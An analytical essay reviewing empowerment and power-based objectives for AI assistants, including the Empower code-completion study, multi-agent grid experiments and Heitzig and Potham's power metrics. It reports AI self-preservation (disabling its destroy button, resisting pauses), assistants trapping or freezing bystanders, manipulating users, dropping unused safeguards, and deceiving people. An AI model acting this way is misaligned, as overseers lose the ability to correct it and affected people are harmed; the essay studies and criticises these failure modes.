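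To find such pieces, Ellis and colleagues use a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. They take a finished program from the training data and cut it at a random point. The model reads the part before the cut, without seeing the problem that the program is meant to solve. They then look for the longest stretch after the cut whose total probability stays above a threshold:

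P(next i tokens | text so far) > 2^(−η),

where η is a number they choose. The assistant learns to write exactly that stretch and stop.

Suppose a programmer has typed "for i in range(" and the program in the training data continues with "len(nums)):", the usual way to go through a list. If the model gives this continuation a probability of 87%, it passes a threshold of 80%. The model gives the next part, the first instruction inside the loop, a probability of only 30%. Including it would lower the combined probability to 26%, so the training example ends at the colon and leaves the programmer to decide what happens inside the loop.

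The inequality shows that predictable text can't have much influence, but not that unpredictable text has any. A programmer's choice between "total" and "result" as a variable name is hard to guess and doesn't affect what the program does, yet the method treats it like the choice of an algorithm. Predictability is also an average over what programmers usually write. If nearly everyone writes "less than" at a certain point in the code, but this program needs "less than or equal to", the assistant will suggest the common version, and the programmer has to catch the error.

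### What the simulated programmers gained

Ellis and colleagues used training data from 4,138 competitive programming problems, each with one attempted solution by a language model, right or wrong. They had no large collection of human work in these experiments. Language models also played the programmer in the main test, which used 554 problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. The simulated programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion, then added up to ten tokens of its own.

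According to the October 2025 abstract, Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant that had learned to write the next 20 tokens, whatever they were. The average in the detailed results is smaller. The table shows how often the finished program passed all its tests.

| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | Trained on next 20 tokens | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
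| Gemma 27B | Llama 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 27B | Qwen 14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 70B | Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% |

The average gain over the 20-token assistants is about 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. Only the small Llama model assisting the large one comes close to 192%, with success rising from 9.7% to 28.2%. Much of that gain comes from a weak baseline, because training on the next 20 tokens had made the assistant worse than it was with no training. Compared with the untrained assistant, Empower's gain is 66%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the 192% figure.

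Empower still had the highest success rate in every pairing, so the selection rule seems to help. It also came first on a score that penalises the text a programmer has to read and write. The number of suggestions the programmer accepts is a less reliable guide to an assistant's usefulness. With Llama as the programmer, untrained assistants limited to ten tokens had more of their suggestions accepted than Empower did, but fewer of the resulting programs worked.

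Two features of the test make the results hard to apply to people. The simulated programmer couldn't change code once it was in the file, so accepting a bad suggestion did permanent damage, and an assistant that wrote only safe text had an advantage. The test also had no condition in which the programmer worked alone, so we can't tell whether Empower helped the programmer or only hindered it less than the other assistants did.

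### Eighteen programmers

In the user study, Ellis and colleagues gave each of 18 people one of two Python problems, one of which was to simulate a player walking around a grid with lava in it. The participants worked for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One assistant was Empower, and the other was the same Llama model without the extra training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens.

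Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more. The reported p-value of 0.015 comes from a one-sided test, which counts only results at least this favorable to Empower. A two-sided test, which also counts equally lopsided results against Empower, gives 0.031, still below the usual limit of 0.05. Eleven participants found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but a split of that size could easily be due to chance.

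In the logs, Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained model, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained model's, which is the 31% increase reported in the abstract. In total, they accepted slightly fewer from Empower, about 17 each compared with 21. They also deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower, 9.6 characters per suggestion compared with 12.9.

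These programmers preferred an assistant that interrupted them less and guessed wrong less often. It is harder to say whether this preference has anything to do with empowerment. The untrained model had no extra training on this kind of code, so the study can't separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of extra training in general, or of making fewer suggestions. Ellis and colleagues asked about relevance, deletions and enjoyment, but not about control, and they don't report whether people finished more of the problem.

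The user study also lowered the probability that a stretch of text had to have, from at least 80% in the simulations to about 6%, because people in a pilot had tended to prefer that version. This is the probability of the whole stretch, so a dozen tokens at 80% each would still pass. Even so, the assistant people liked was trained to write a good deal of text that the model could not predict with confidence.

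### Options that people rarely use

Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to assistants that act on a person's behalf. The assistant would take an action for the person when it can predict that she would take it herself, which sounds convenient for filling in forms.

Having an assistant take over a person's predictable decisions is less attractive for oversight. If a manager has to approve an AI's purchases and approves 99 out of 100, her decision is highly predictable, with an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so an assistant following this rule would approve the purchases itself. It would then also approve the one she would have rejected, which is the purchase her review is meant to catch.

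An unused off switch is the extreme case. If a user has never asked an obedient chatbot to stop, her option to stop it has an effective empowerment of 0, although its channel capacity is 1 bit. Disconnecting the switch would lower her empowerment but not her effective empowerment. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment therefore has no reason to preserve a safeguard that nobody has used yet.

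### When the AI can change the behavior behind its score

Under ordinary empowerment, a person's habits don't affect the score for the situation she is in, so an AI gains nothing there by changing them. Under effective empowerment, her habits are part of the score. The mutual information is

I(action; later state) = H(action) − H(action | later state).

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the two terms as variety and reliability: an agent has more empowerment if its actions are varied and each is reliably connected to its result. An AI can increase both without giving a person any new options. It can increase variety by making her less predictable, and reliability by steering her toward actions with clearly distinct results.

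Suppose a user knows what she wants and nearly always asks a chatbot to continue. If the chatbot makes her so doubtful that she asks it to stop or continue more or less at random, and it obeys her each time, her effective empowerment goes up. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* explains that this is built into the measure, because maximizing this kind of information requires randomness, while a person who pursues a goal well has less and less reason to act randomly. Someone with one settled goal who always takes the best step toward it has an effective empowerment of zero.

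The change of measure does help with one kind of manipulation. An assistant could talk a person out of ever going into the garden without lowering her empowerment, but this would lower her effective empowerment in the hall, because she would make fewer different choices there. An AI therefore lowers its score if it wears people down until they always do the same thing. But the score also counts later steps. If the garden doors lock behind her, one trip ends all her later choices, so the assistant may still score higher by keeping her inside.

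Other manipulation doesn't change the score. The chatbot described earlier persuades its user to stay when leaving would be better for her, and to leave when staying would be better, and then obeys her. The two situations are equally common, so she asks to stay half the time and to leave half the time, just as she would if the chatbot left her alone. Her effective empowerment is 1 bit with or without the manipulation.

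Effective empowerment can be high even when the person's choice has no effect. Suppose a travel assistant picks a city at random, talks its user into asking for that city, and would have booked it whatever she said. Her requests match the bookings perfectly, so the mutual information between them is high. Ordinary empowerment avoids this mistake because it is calculated by setting her request directly, which would leave the booking unchanged, whereas effective empowerment is calculated from observed behaviour. The mistake disappears if the recorded state includes the city the assistant picked, because her request is then entirely predictable. Myers and colleagues assume that the person and the assistant share the same state, and they warn that an assistant that can restrict its own observations might exploit the score.

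Their kitchen experiments couldn't have shown much of this, because the simulated cook always chose with the same probabilities in the same situation. The assistant could change what the cook did only by changing the situation, not by making the cook doubtful or compliant.

Empower avoids the problem during training for a different reason. The assistant learns from existing text, which doesn't show how its suggestions affect people, so it can't learn to change people to get a better score. This holds only while the text is independent of the assistant. If developers retrain it on code that people wrote with its help, and its suggestions have made their code more alike, longer stretches will pass the threshold. The next version will then write more and leave less to the programmer.

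## When empowering one person weakens another

The formulas so far score the options or actions of one person, but many assistants will work around several people. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses caregiving as an example. A care robot may aim to widen what a patient can do in general, which makes empowerment a natural objective, but the patient's relatives and other caregivers use the same rooms. The researchers found that an assistant that maximizes one person's empowerment can reduce someone else's, even though its objective doesn't mention that person.

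The team studied this in Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds with an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square, which then reappears somewhere else. Walls and boxes can block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes. Its training reward depends only on the user, so any effect it has on the bystander is a side effect.

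### Disempowered compared with what?

An assistant with policy π disempowers the bystander if

J(π) < J(π₀),

where J is the bystander's empowerment summed over time, with later steps counting for less, and π₀ is a reference policy. In the experiments, π₀ is an assistant that acts at random.

To estimate a person's empowerment in a given position, the computer tries each action they could take, moves everyone at random for two more steps, and records the square where the person ends up. The score is the mutual information between the first action and the final square, with every first action equally likely, so it is neither channel capacity nor effective empowerment.

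The choice of reference policy determines whether failing to free the bystander trapped in a corner counts as disempowering him. The user's goal never appears in his corner, so the assistant gains nothing by moving the box that traps him, and it leaves him there. A random assistant would sometimes move the box by accident, so by this definition the trained assistant disempowers him. If the reference were the null policy, he would have lost nothing.

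The team also proved a condition for disempowerment. Suppose some actions raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ. Let η measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the random one does, and let ε be the most the bystander could gain from all other differences between the two assistants. If ηδ > ε, the trained assistant disempowers the bystander. This is nearly true by definition, since it says that the bystander loses overall if his losses exceed his largest possible gains. Nobody can calculate η from the layout of a room, because it depends on what the assistant has learned to do there.

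### From blocked goals to frozen bystanders

The team generated 400 random layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four sets of abilities. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's inferred goal. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes empowerment | Infers the goal |
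|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives could easily be due to chance in the first two rows, but not in the last two. More ability didn't always make things worse. The empowerment assistant's rate fell from 56% to 31% once it could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without hindering the bystander.

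In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes pushed some toward the bystander's goal. It couldn't pull them back, so it stood on the goal square for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to get in. The empowerment score counts this as losing one square among several, although it was the only square the bystander wanted. In another layout, an assistant that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stood in it until the user headed toward it.

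The assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when he tried to move near the user. The team explains the 96% by suggesting that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumes that he moves at random, so they think it gives the assistant less reason to stop him. But the reference policy may also have kept the 27% low. An assistant that picks actions at random will sometimes freeze the bystander, so a trained assistant can occasionally freeze him without leaving him worse off than the random one does.

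The percentages also depend on how the layouts were made. The program that generates them starts the user where boxes can hem her in and tries to keep boxes off the bystander's path to his goal, so the user has much to gain from help and the bystander has more to lose. The rates show that disempowerment doesn't require a specially designed trap, but they don't measure how common it would be in a real building.

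### One box, move by move

A simpler grid shows how an assistant can do this without any reason to harm the bystander. In a row of seven squares, the user is in square 1, the bystander is in square 7, and a box in square 3 separates them. Neither person can pass the box, but the assistant can slide it along the row. If both people have enough time to reach every square on their own side, each person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares on that side.

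| Position of the box | User | Bystander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 3 | 2 squares, 1 bit | 4 squares, 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Square 4 | 3 squares, 1.58 bits | 3 squares, 1.58 bits | 3.17 bits |
| Square 5 | 4 squares, 2 bits | 2 squares, 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Square 6 | 5 squares, 2.32 bits | 1 square, 0 bits | 2.32 bits |

Each move to the right gives the user one more square and takes one from the bystander. An assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment makes all three moves, which leaves the bystander unable to move. If the user only wanted to reach square 2, she could have done so before the assistant moved anything, so the bystander's loss did not help her.

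### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious remedy is to maximize the sum of the two people's empowerment, which the team calls joint empowerment. In the row of squares, the assistant then stops with the box in square 4. This is fine if the user wants to reach square 2 or 3, but she can't reach square 5, even though the assistant could have let her through.

The team found a similar tradeoff in Disempower-Grid. They tested joint empowerment in 110 layouts where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the other 48%. Yang and colleagues had described extensions of empowerment that help one person without harming another, but across the 106 layouts this one raised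 the bystander's reward and lowered the user's.

Adding up bits also protects the bystander less than the row of squares suggests. There, the sum is largest when the squares are split evenly, because halving a person's options removes one bit however few are left. But suppose that sealing the bystander into 1 square instead of leaving him 4 would give the user 16 squares instead of 2. She would gain 3 bits and he would lose 2, so the assistant would seal him in.

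The team credits joint empowerment to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020), but that paper defines it differently, as the channel capacity from everyone's combined actions to the next state. For example, suppose a corridor light has a switch at each end, and pressing either one switches the light between on and off. Two people acting together fully control the light, so their joint capacity is 1 bit. If each assumes that the other presses at random, neither can affect whether the light ends up on, so their separate scores add up to 0. Van der Heiden and colleagues wanted cooperating agents to stay responsive to one another, and they describe the quantity as the empowerment of the group seen as a single organism. It suits a team with a shared goal, but it doesn't show which member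 has control.

Either version can also count options that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* compares two ways a robot could treat a person who has one of four goals. It can let her reach any of the four, or block them all and let her flip seven unrelated switches. Over three steps, the switches give her 9 bits of empowerment, while access to the goals gives her about 3.7. An assistant that maximizes joint empowerment could therefore shut a bystander out of the kitchen and offset the lost empowerment by providing useless switches.

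### Whose control counts

The team gave the user and the bystander equal weight and acknowledged that there is no established answer to who should come first. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, make this choice explicit with "caring coefficients", which set how much an AI counts each person's future reward. In their example, a robot, Alice and Bob are trying to reach an exit. Each loses 1 point per step, and Alice loses 20 if anyone walks on her flowers. If the robot gives Alice a weight of 0, it cuts through her garden. At a weight of 1, it walks around. At a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence that protects the flowers, because her loss of 20 now counts as 200. The fence also blocks Bob's shortcut, so he must take the longer path, even though the robot gives his interests the same weight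 as before.

Alamdari and colleagues also consider other rules. The AI could judge a situation by how the worst-off person would fare, or count the tasks that other people might want to do and could still start. It could also lose reward for making others worse off than they were at the start, but gain none for improving their position. Under that last rule, the assistant would lose no reward for leaving the bystander in his corner.

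Another approach is to make everyone a user. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that works for several people whose interests may differ widely. Results from voting theory suggest that these people may have reason to mislead the robot about what they want. In one version, they first show their preferences by making choices themselves, and the robot then maximizes the sum of their payoffs. Anyone who makes a misleading choice gives up some of their own payoff, which reduces the temptation. An assistant that maximizes empowerment doesn't ask for anyone's preferences, so a bystander can neither exaggerate his preferences nor tell the assistant that he needs the kitchen more than the garden.

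The definitions based on shutdown have the same problem. Carey and Everitt's model has only one human. Suppose an assistant clears a user's room by stacking her boxes against her flatmate's door. It would stop if she asked, and shutting it down would not harm her, but she has no reason to ask because the arrangement suits her. The assistant can therefore be shutdown instructable while the flatmate is stuck in his room. If he gets a shutdown button too, he can protect himself, but he can also switch off help that she depends on.

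A definition of "human control" has to specify which human it means. A definition that is sound for the person it names can still let an AI take control away from everyone else, without anyone intending it. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, found a similar effect in a simulated flock. They had 99 of its 100 members maximize the empowerment of one leader, measured as the leader's control over its own direction. The 99 lined up with one another while the leader moved the opposite way, reducing their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's.

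In another of their simulations, an elastic tendon joined two pendulums that could each apply a turning force. When each maximized its own empowerment and one was much stronger, the strong one tended to swing upright and hold the weak one back. If they were about equally strong, both could stand upright, though usually with less empowerment than a dominant pendulum had. When one maximized the other's empowerment instead, the other could stand upright even in some cases where it was too weak to do so by itself.

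### What a grid leaves out of a home or hospital

The people in Disempower-Grid are programs that take the shortest path to their goals. The bystander can't complain, ask the assistant to move, or get a nurse to overrule it. Real people would, which might end some conflicts quickly. They might also give up after being blocked a few times, and the loss would then last longer than the obstruction. The team suggests later work on bystanders who adapt and on settings where people and assistants can't see everything.

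A hospital also has good reasons to limit what people can do. A locked medicine cabinet reduces a visitor's options, so under the definition, an assistant that keeps it locked disempowers him if a random assistant would sometimes open it. Whether that is a fault depends on who is entitled to open the cabinet, and the grid has no such roles.

The assistant in the grid also can't talk to anyone. In a home, an assistant could persuade the bystander to stay in his room while the user has the kitchen to herself. As with the garden doors, persuading him not to use his options would not lower his empowerment.

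## Power as the ability to reach many possible goals

Someone can have a lot of empowerment and still be unable to get anything she wants. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo suggested a measure that starts from goals instead. Take a range of goals that a person might have, imagine her with each of them in turn, and work out how well she would do. Her power is the average:

power = average over g of E[success at g | do(goal = g)],

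where do(goal = g) means that we set her goal to g by hand.

In the hall with four doors, an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment has a reason to keep her inside if the garden doors lock behind her. Keeping her inside lowers the assistant's score under Ngo's measure. She would succeed if she wanted to be in the kitchen or the study but fail if she wanted to be in the garden, so her average success across the three goals is ⅔. If the assistant lets her go wherever she likes, the average is 1.

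Ngo hoped that an AI with this objective would also be corrigible. An AI that learns what people want may stop deferring to them once it thinks it knows. An AI scored on a range of goals never stops for that reason, because the goals it considers unlikely still count toward its score. It would have to let people pursue their goals while keeping them from destroying their own ability to do so. How it balanced the two would depend on which goals were in the range, though Ngo hoped it would not depend on them much.

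### Imagined people and real ones

The imagined people can be very odd, such as humans who value paperclips instead of love. To work out how someone would fare if humans were like that, an AI has to reason about a world that makes no sense given basic knowledge of evolution. There may be no sensible answer to what the AI would do in that world, or the AI might notice that the situation was hypothetical and behave accordingly.

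Setting the person's goal with do() avoids having to imagine a different evolutionary history, but the goal then changes suddenly and for no reason. The best policy might be to wait for such a change and then devote everything to the new goal, which does not help someone whose goals stay the same. Ngo replied that we already imagine people with other goals whenever we think of them as agents, so this intervention is no more unnatural than others.

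One reader asked about a superintelligent AI that alters someone's mind until she values only power. The AI would never have to stop her from spending her power, because she would be able to spend it but wouldn't want to. Ngo's formula doesn't capture this change, because do(goal = g) sets her goal regardless of what produced it. The AI neither gains nor loses by changing what she wants, as long as she would still do equally well at the other goals if she had them. Ngo agreed that many concepts become fragile when a superintelligence is involved, but thought that empowerment might hold up longer than corrigibility.

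The same reader imagined an AI handing someone the "control panel of the universe". The person has all the information she needs to operate it but isn't clever enough to do so, and almost any buttons she is likely to press will produce more paperclips. This example worried Ngo less, because any sensible model of a person has to include the limits of her intelligence.

### Measuring one person's power

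In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) built such limits into a detailed measure of goal-attainment power, which they revised a year later in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They define a goal as a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which a person is in the garden. Their AI needs a model of the world and a model of how she would behave if she had each goal, including her mistakes, her habits and what she expects other people to do, but it never tries to find out which goal she has.

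Each goal g gets a score c(g) between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if she has already reached the goal and 0 if she has no chance of reaching it. Otherwise, it is the average of her possible scores one step later, multiplied by a discount γ slightly below 1. The score is therefore the probability that she would reach the goal if she tried, reduced slightly for each step it takes. With γ = 0.99, a 90% chance of being in the garden in two steps gives a score of 0.99² × 0.9, or about 0.88.

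Heitzig and Potham derive most of this from six axioms. One is that the score can depend only on the probabilities of what happens when she pursues the goal. The axioms leave some freedom in how to average and discount, and the researchers took the simplest option, which they describe as a pragmatic choice.

The scores for all the goals then combine into one number, in bits:

W = log₂ Σ c(g)^ζ,

where ζ is a number greater than 1. Here the axioms do determine the formula.

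| Requirement | What it forces |
|---|---|
| It doesn't matter which goal has which score, a higher score always means more power, a goal with the same score in two situations can't affect which one ranks higher, and unreachable goals add nothing | Power depends on a sum with one term per goal |
| Moving some score from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | The terms grow faster than the scores |
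| Multiplying every score by the same factor, as a delay does, never changes which situation ranks higher | Each term has the form c(g)^ζ, with ζ > 1 |
| Power in two unrelated situations adds up | Power is the logarithm of the sum |

The second requirement makes the AI prefer reliable options. For example, one person might be able to choose between two certain outcomes, and another between two coin tosses, each of which leads to one of two different outcomes. With ζ = 2, the first person has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. The second can give any one of four goals a 50% chance, and so has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

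Summing the squares of someone's chances of reaching each goal can count her as more powerful even when she is less likely to get what she wants. If her chances at two goals change from 60% and 40% to 90% and 10%, the sum rises from 0.52 to 0.82. But if she wanted the second goal, her chance of reaching it has dropped by three quarters.

Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits. If chance picks among k equally likely outcomes instead, the person has −log₂ k bits.

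### The same box, scored differently

Goal-attainment power handles the problem of the unlabeled buttons well. Four buttons that lead to different futures give a person 2 bits of empowerment with or without labels. Her goal-attainment power is also 2 bits if the buttons have labels. Without labels, she has a one-in-four chance of getting whichever future she wants, so her power is log₂ (4 × 1/16) = −2 bits. An AI scored on this measure would therefore gain little by giving her even very powerful controls unless it also taught her to use them.

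*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that, for a single choice by a perfectly rational person, goal-attainment power with ζ = 1 is at least as large as empowerment if every outcome is a possible goal. This no longer holds once people make mistakes, because mistakes lower goal-attainment power but not empowerment.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* connects the two measures over several steps through how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If the person can reliably attain whatever she pursues, the observer must be able to learn a lot, so her goal-attainment power sets a minimum on this amount, while her empowerment sets a maximum. An assistant that raises her goal-attainment power therefore raises the guaranteed minimum, whereas one that raises her empowerment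 raises only the maximum.

The paper also compares the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 situations. Empowerment and goal-attainment power rank two situations from the same environment in the same order about 79% of the time. The environments favored agreement, since every outcome was a possible goal and there were no useless switches to inflate empowerment.

### Adding up people, days and risks

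An AI that affects many people needs a way to combine their power. The formula is

total = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW),

with one term per person. The number ξ is greater than 0 and sets how strongly the AI favors people with little power. A person with few bits contributes a large term, which lowers the total. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each contribute ¼ + ¼ = 0.5, while two people with 1 bit and 3 bits contribute ½ + ⅛ = 0.625. The even split has the smaller sum and therefore the higher total.

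An assistant that maximizes the sum of people's bits could seal a bystander into one square instead of leaving him four, if this gave the user 16 squares instead of two. With ξ = 1, the new formula instead has the assistant minimize the sum of the reciprocals of these numbers. Sealing the bystander in would raise that sum from ¼ + ½ = 0.75 to 1 + 1/16 ≈ 1.06, so the assistant would not seal him in.

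In general, the formula protects a person's last bit of choice. If everyone has 1 bit and ξ = 1, no gain to one other person can make up for reducing someone to 0 bits, but gains to two others can if each ends up with more than 2 bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that the protection holds against gains to k other people if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. To protect someone against gains to a million others, designers would need to set ξ to about 20, and the AI would then attend almost entirely to whoever had the least power.

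Two axioms matter most here. One is the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics, under which moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. The other is that adding an all-powerful person to the group changes nothing.

The paper combines amounts of power across time, and then across possible outcomes, with formulas of the same kind. These formulas rank a steady 2 bits above 1 bit today and 3 tomorrow, and a certain 2 bits above a coin flip between 1 and 3. The axioms also allow a formula that is neutral between steady and uneven power, and one that favors uneven power. Heitzig and Potham chose theirs because they wanted the AI to avoid unevenness and risk, so this part of the objective is a value judgment that does not follow from the axioms.

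An AI that favors an equal split of power may still split resources unequally. Suppose it can divide one unit of a resource between two people, and an amount m gives a person m² bits of power. An equal split gives each person ¼ bit. With ξ = 1, the AI instead gives everything to one of them, because ½ + 1 is less than 0.84 + 0.84. Heitzig and Potham find that the AI splits resources equally when each extra unit adds as much power as the last, or less. They consider the case where each unit adds the same amount plausible for money.

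The AI maximizes the result only "softly", meaning that it is more likely to take actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the best one. This is meant to limit the damage if the formula leaves out an important part of what power is.

### Nineteen options and no more

An AI that maximizes empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. To see what the new measure recommends, Heitzig and Potham consider a menu of k options, each of which fulfills a different goal. The person picks the right one with probability

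e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

where β measures how reliably she chooses. Each extra option adds a goal but makes her more likely to pick the wrong one. Her power is highest at

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19 options.

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Goal-attainment power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 bits | 3.32 bits |
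| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

A hundred options leave her with less power than five, which matches most people's experience of long menus. But when ζ = 2, she picks the wrong item almost half the time from the menu that scores highest. When ζ = 3, the highest-scoring menu has nine or ten options, and she gets what she wants about 70% of the time. Someone who had to live with her choices might prefer five options, which would get her what she wants 83% of the time, but she can't choose the value of ζ under this objective.

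Designers could also raise β, for instance by ordering the options sensibly. Heitzig and Potham let β depend on the situation, which gives the AI a reason to bring about situations in which people choose well.

### Asking twice

Because the measure accounts for mistakes, the AI sometimes asks people to confirm an order. Suppose a user wants the AI to do either A or B, and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The AI can require her to give the same order k times in a row. If she contradicts herself, they start again. A larger k prevents more errors but takes longer, and each step multiplies the score by γ = 0.99. The table gives her score for the option she wants, calculated with the formulas from the two papers.

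| Times she must give the order | 2025 formula | 2026 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.984 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.988 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.980 | 0.941 |

In the 2026 version, the AI asks for the order twice, the second time to confirm it. In the 2025 version, it asks three times, because that version leaves out the delay during the final, successful round. The differences between two and three are small in both columns, so the exact number matters less than the fact that the AI checks at all. An AI that maximizes empowerment has no reason to check, since empowerment doesn't include mistakes.

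These figures are for an AI that values only the user's current power. If it also values her later power, it asks more often, because she keeps the choice between A and B until it obeys. Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually, because otherwise she could never have attained either goal.

The AI also has a reason to make promises. In one of their examples, it has two buttons and can do A or B. If it simply does one of them, the user has 0 bits of power. If it commits to doing A when she presses the first button and B when she presses the second, she can get whichever she wants, so she has 1 bit. If it reacts to the buttons but doesn't tell her how, she has to guess, and her power is log₂ (2 × ¼) = −1 bit. The AI therefore does best by labeling its buttons and keeping to the labels.

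This result depends on how the AI models what people believe about it. In the 2025 version, the AI assumes that the user expects the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham made this assumption to give the AI a reason to commit itself, not because they thought people are that suspicious. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, it is enough that the user considers possible every action the AI hasn't ruled out.

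### Choices that can't be undone

Ngo's measure was meant to credit an AI for letting people use their power. The long-term objective partly brings back the old problem, because it counts what a person will be able to do later as well as what she could do now. The AI therefore loses points when she makes a choice that closes off others.

Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a pill that puts whoever takes it into a permanent coma. Having the pill slightly increases a person's power because it adds a goal she could attain, but taking it leaves her able to attain only one goal, staying alive. If she can otherwise reach the equivalent of 100 goals and the AI's discount factor is 0.99, the AI will give her the pill only when the chance that she takes it at any step is less than about one in a million.

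Few people would object to that, but the calculation uses only the fact that the pill irreversibly reduces the goals she can reach from 100 to one. The result would be the same for a vow to enter a closed monastery that removed as many options, even though some people make such vows gladly. The AI would let her have the option of taking the vow only if it was almost certain that she wouldn't take it.

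### A pause button but no destroy button

A helpful AI also increases people's power by continuing to run, so the same reasoning applies to its own off switches. In an example from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a user can reach the equivalent of 100 goals with the AI running and 90 without it. The AI decides whether to enable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. Each button it enables adds one goal to her total. If she pauses the AI, she loses its help until she restarts it, and if she destroys it, she loses that help permanently.

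With a discount of 0.99, the AI enables the pause button if it expects her to pause it less than about 9% of the time. This limit falls as the AI makes itself more useful and she comes to depend on it, so the AI becomes less willing to let her pause it. If she could reach only 50 goals without the AI, the limit would be about 1%.

In the original example, the limit for the destroy button is roughly one in a thousand per step. In most settings, the AI therefore disables its destroy button and leaves the pause button working. It might keep both if it thought the user would almost never destroy it, and it might disable both if she was likely to pause it often or relied on it heavily.

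Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility would rule this out, since a corrigible system tolerates attempts to turn it off. Heitzig and Potham do expect their AI to be corrigible, but the corrigible behavior they mention is asking for confirmation and hesitating to make irreversible changes. They say openly that the objective gives the AI a tendency to protect its own existence. They reply that such effects occur only when they increase people's total power, as the formula measures it, and so aren't clearly undesirable.

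That reply is weakest in the cases a destroy button is meant for. The example assumes that the user can do more with the AI than without it, and people want a destroy button in case this is false, for instance because the AI's model of the world is wrong or the formula leaves something out. An AI that overestimates its own usefulness would disable the button for the same reason a useful one would, and its user could no longer correct the mistake.

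The proposed fix is to have the AI assume that, at every step, there is a small chance it will stop working or start minimizing human power. The first assumption gives it a reason not to let people depend on it too much. The second might give it a reason to keep a destroy button, since people would be better off destroying a corrupted AI than leaving it on. How much difference this makes would depend on the assumed probability of corruption, which somebody has to choose.

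### When a false belief helps

The measure penalizes some kinds of deception. If an AI misleads a person about which door leads to the garden, she is less likely to get there, so her score for that goal falls. But if a false belief makes people better at reaching their goals, the AI has a reason to encourage it.

Heitzig and Potham show this with two people who each want one thing and can either cooperate or defect. The table gives a person's chance of success for each combination of their choices.

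| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| She defects | 1 | 1/6 |

Each person does better by cooperating if the other defects, and by defecting if the other cooperates. If both have correct beliefs about each other, one defects and is certain to succeed, while the other cooperates and has a one-in-three chance of success. If the AI instead convinces each of them that the other will defect, both cooperate, and each has a ¾ chance of success. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this lowers the sum that the AI is meant to keep low from 1 + 9 = 10 to about 3.6.

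Both people are now wrong about each other. Their chances are better overall and more equal, but one person's chance of success has fallen from 100% to 75% without that person having any say. The AI doesn't need a selfish goal to mislead them, because its objective measures what people attain and gives no weight to whether they understood their situation.

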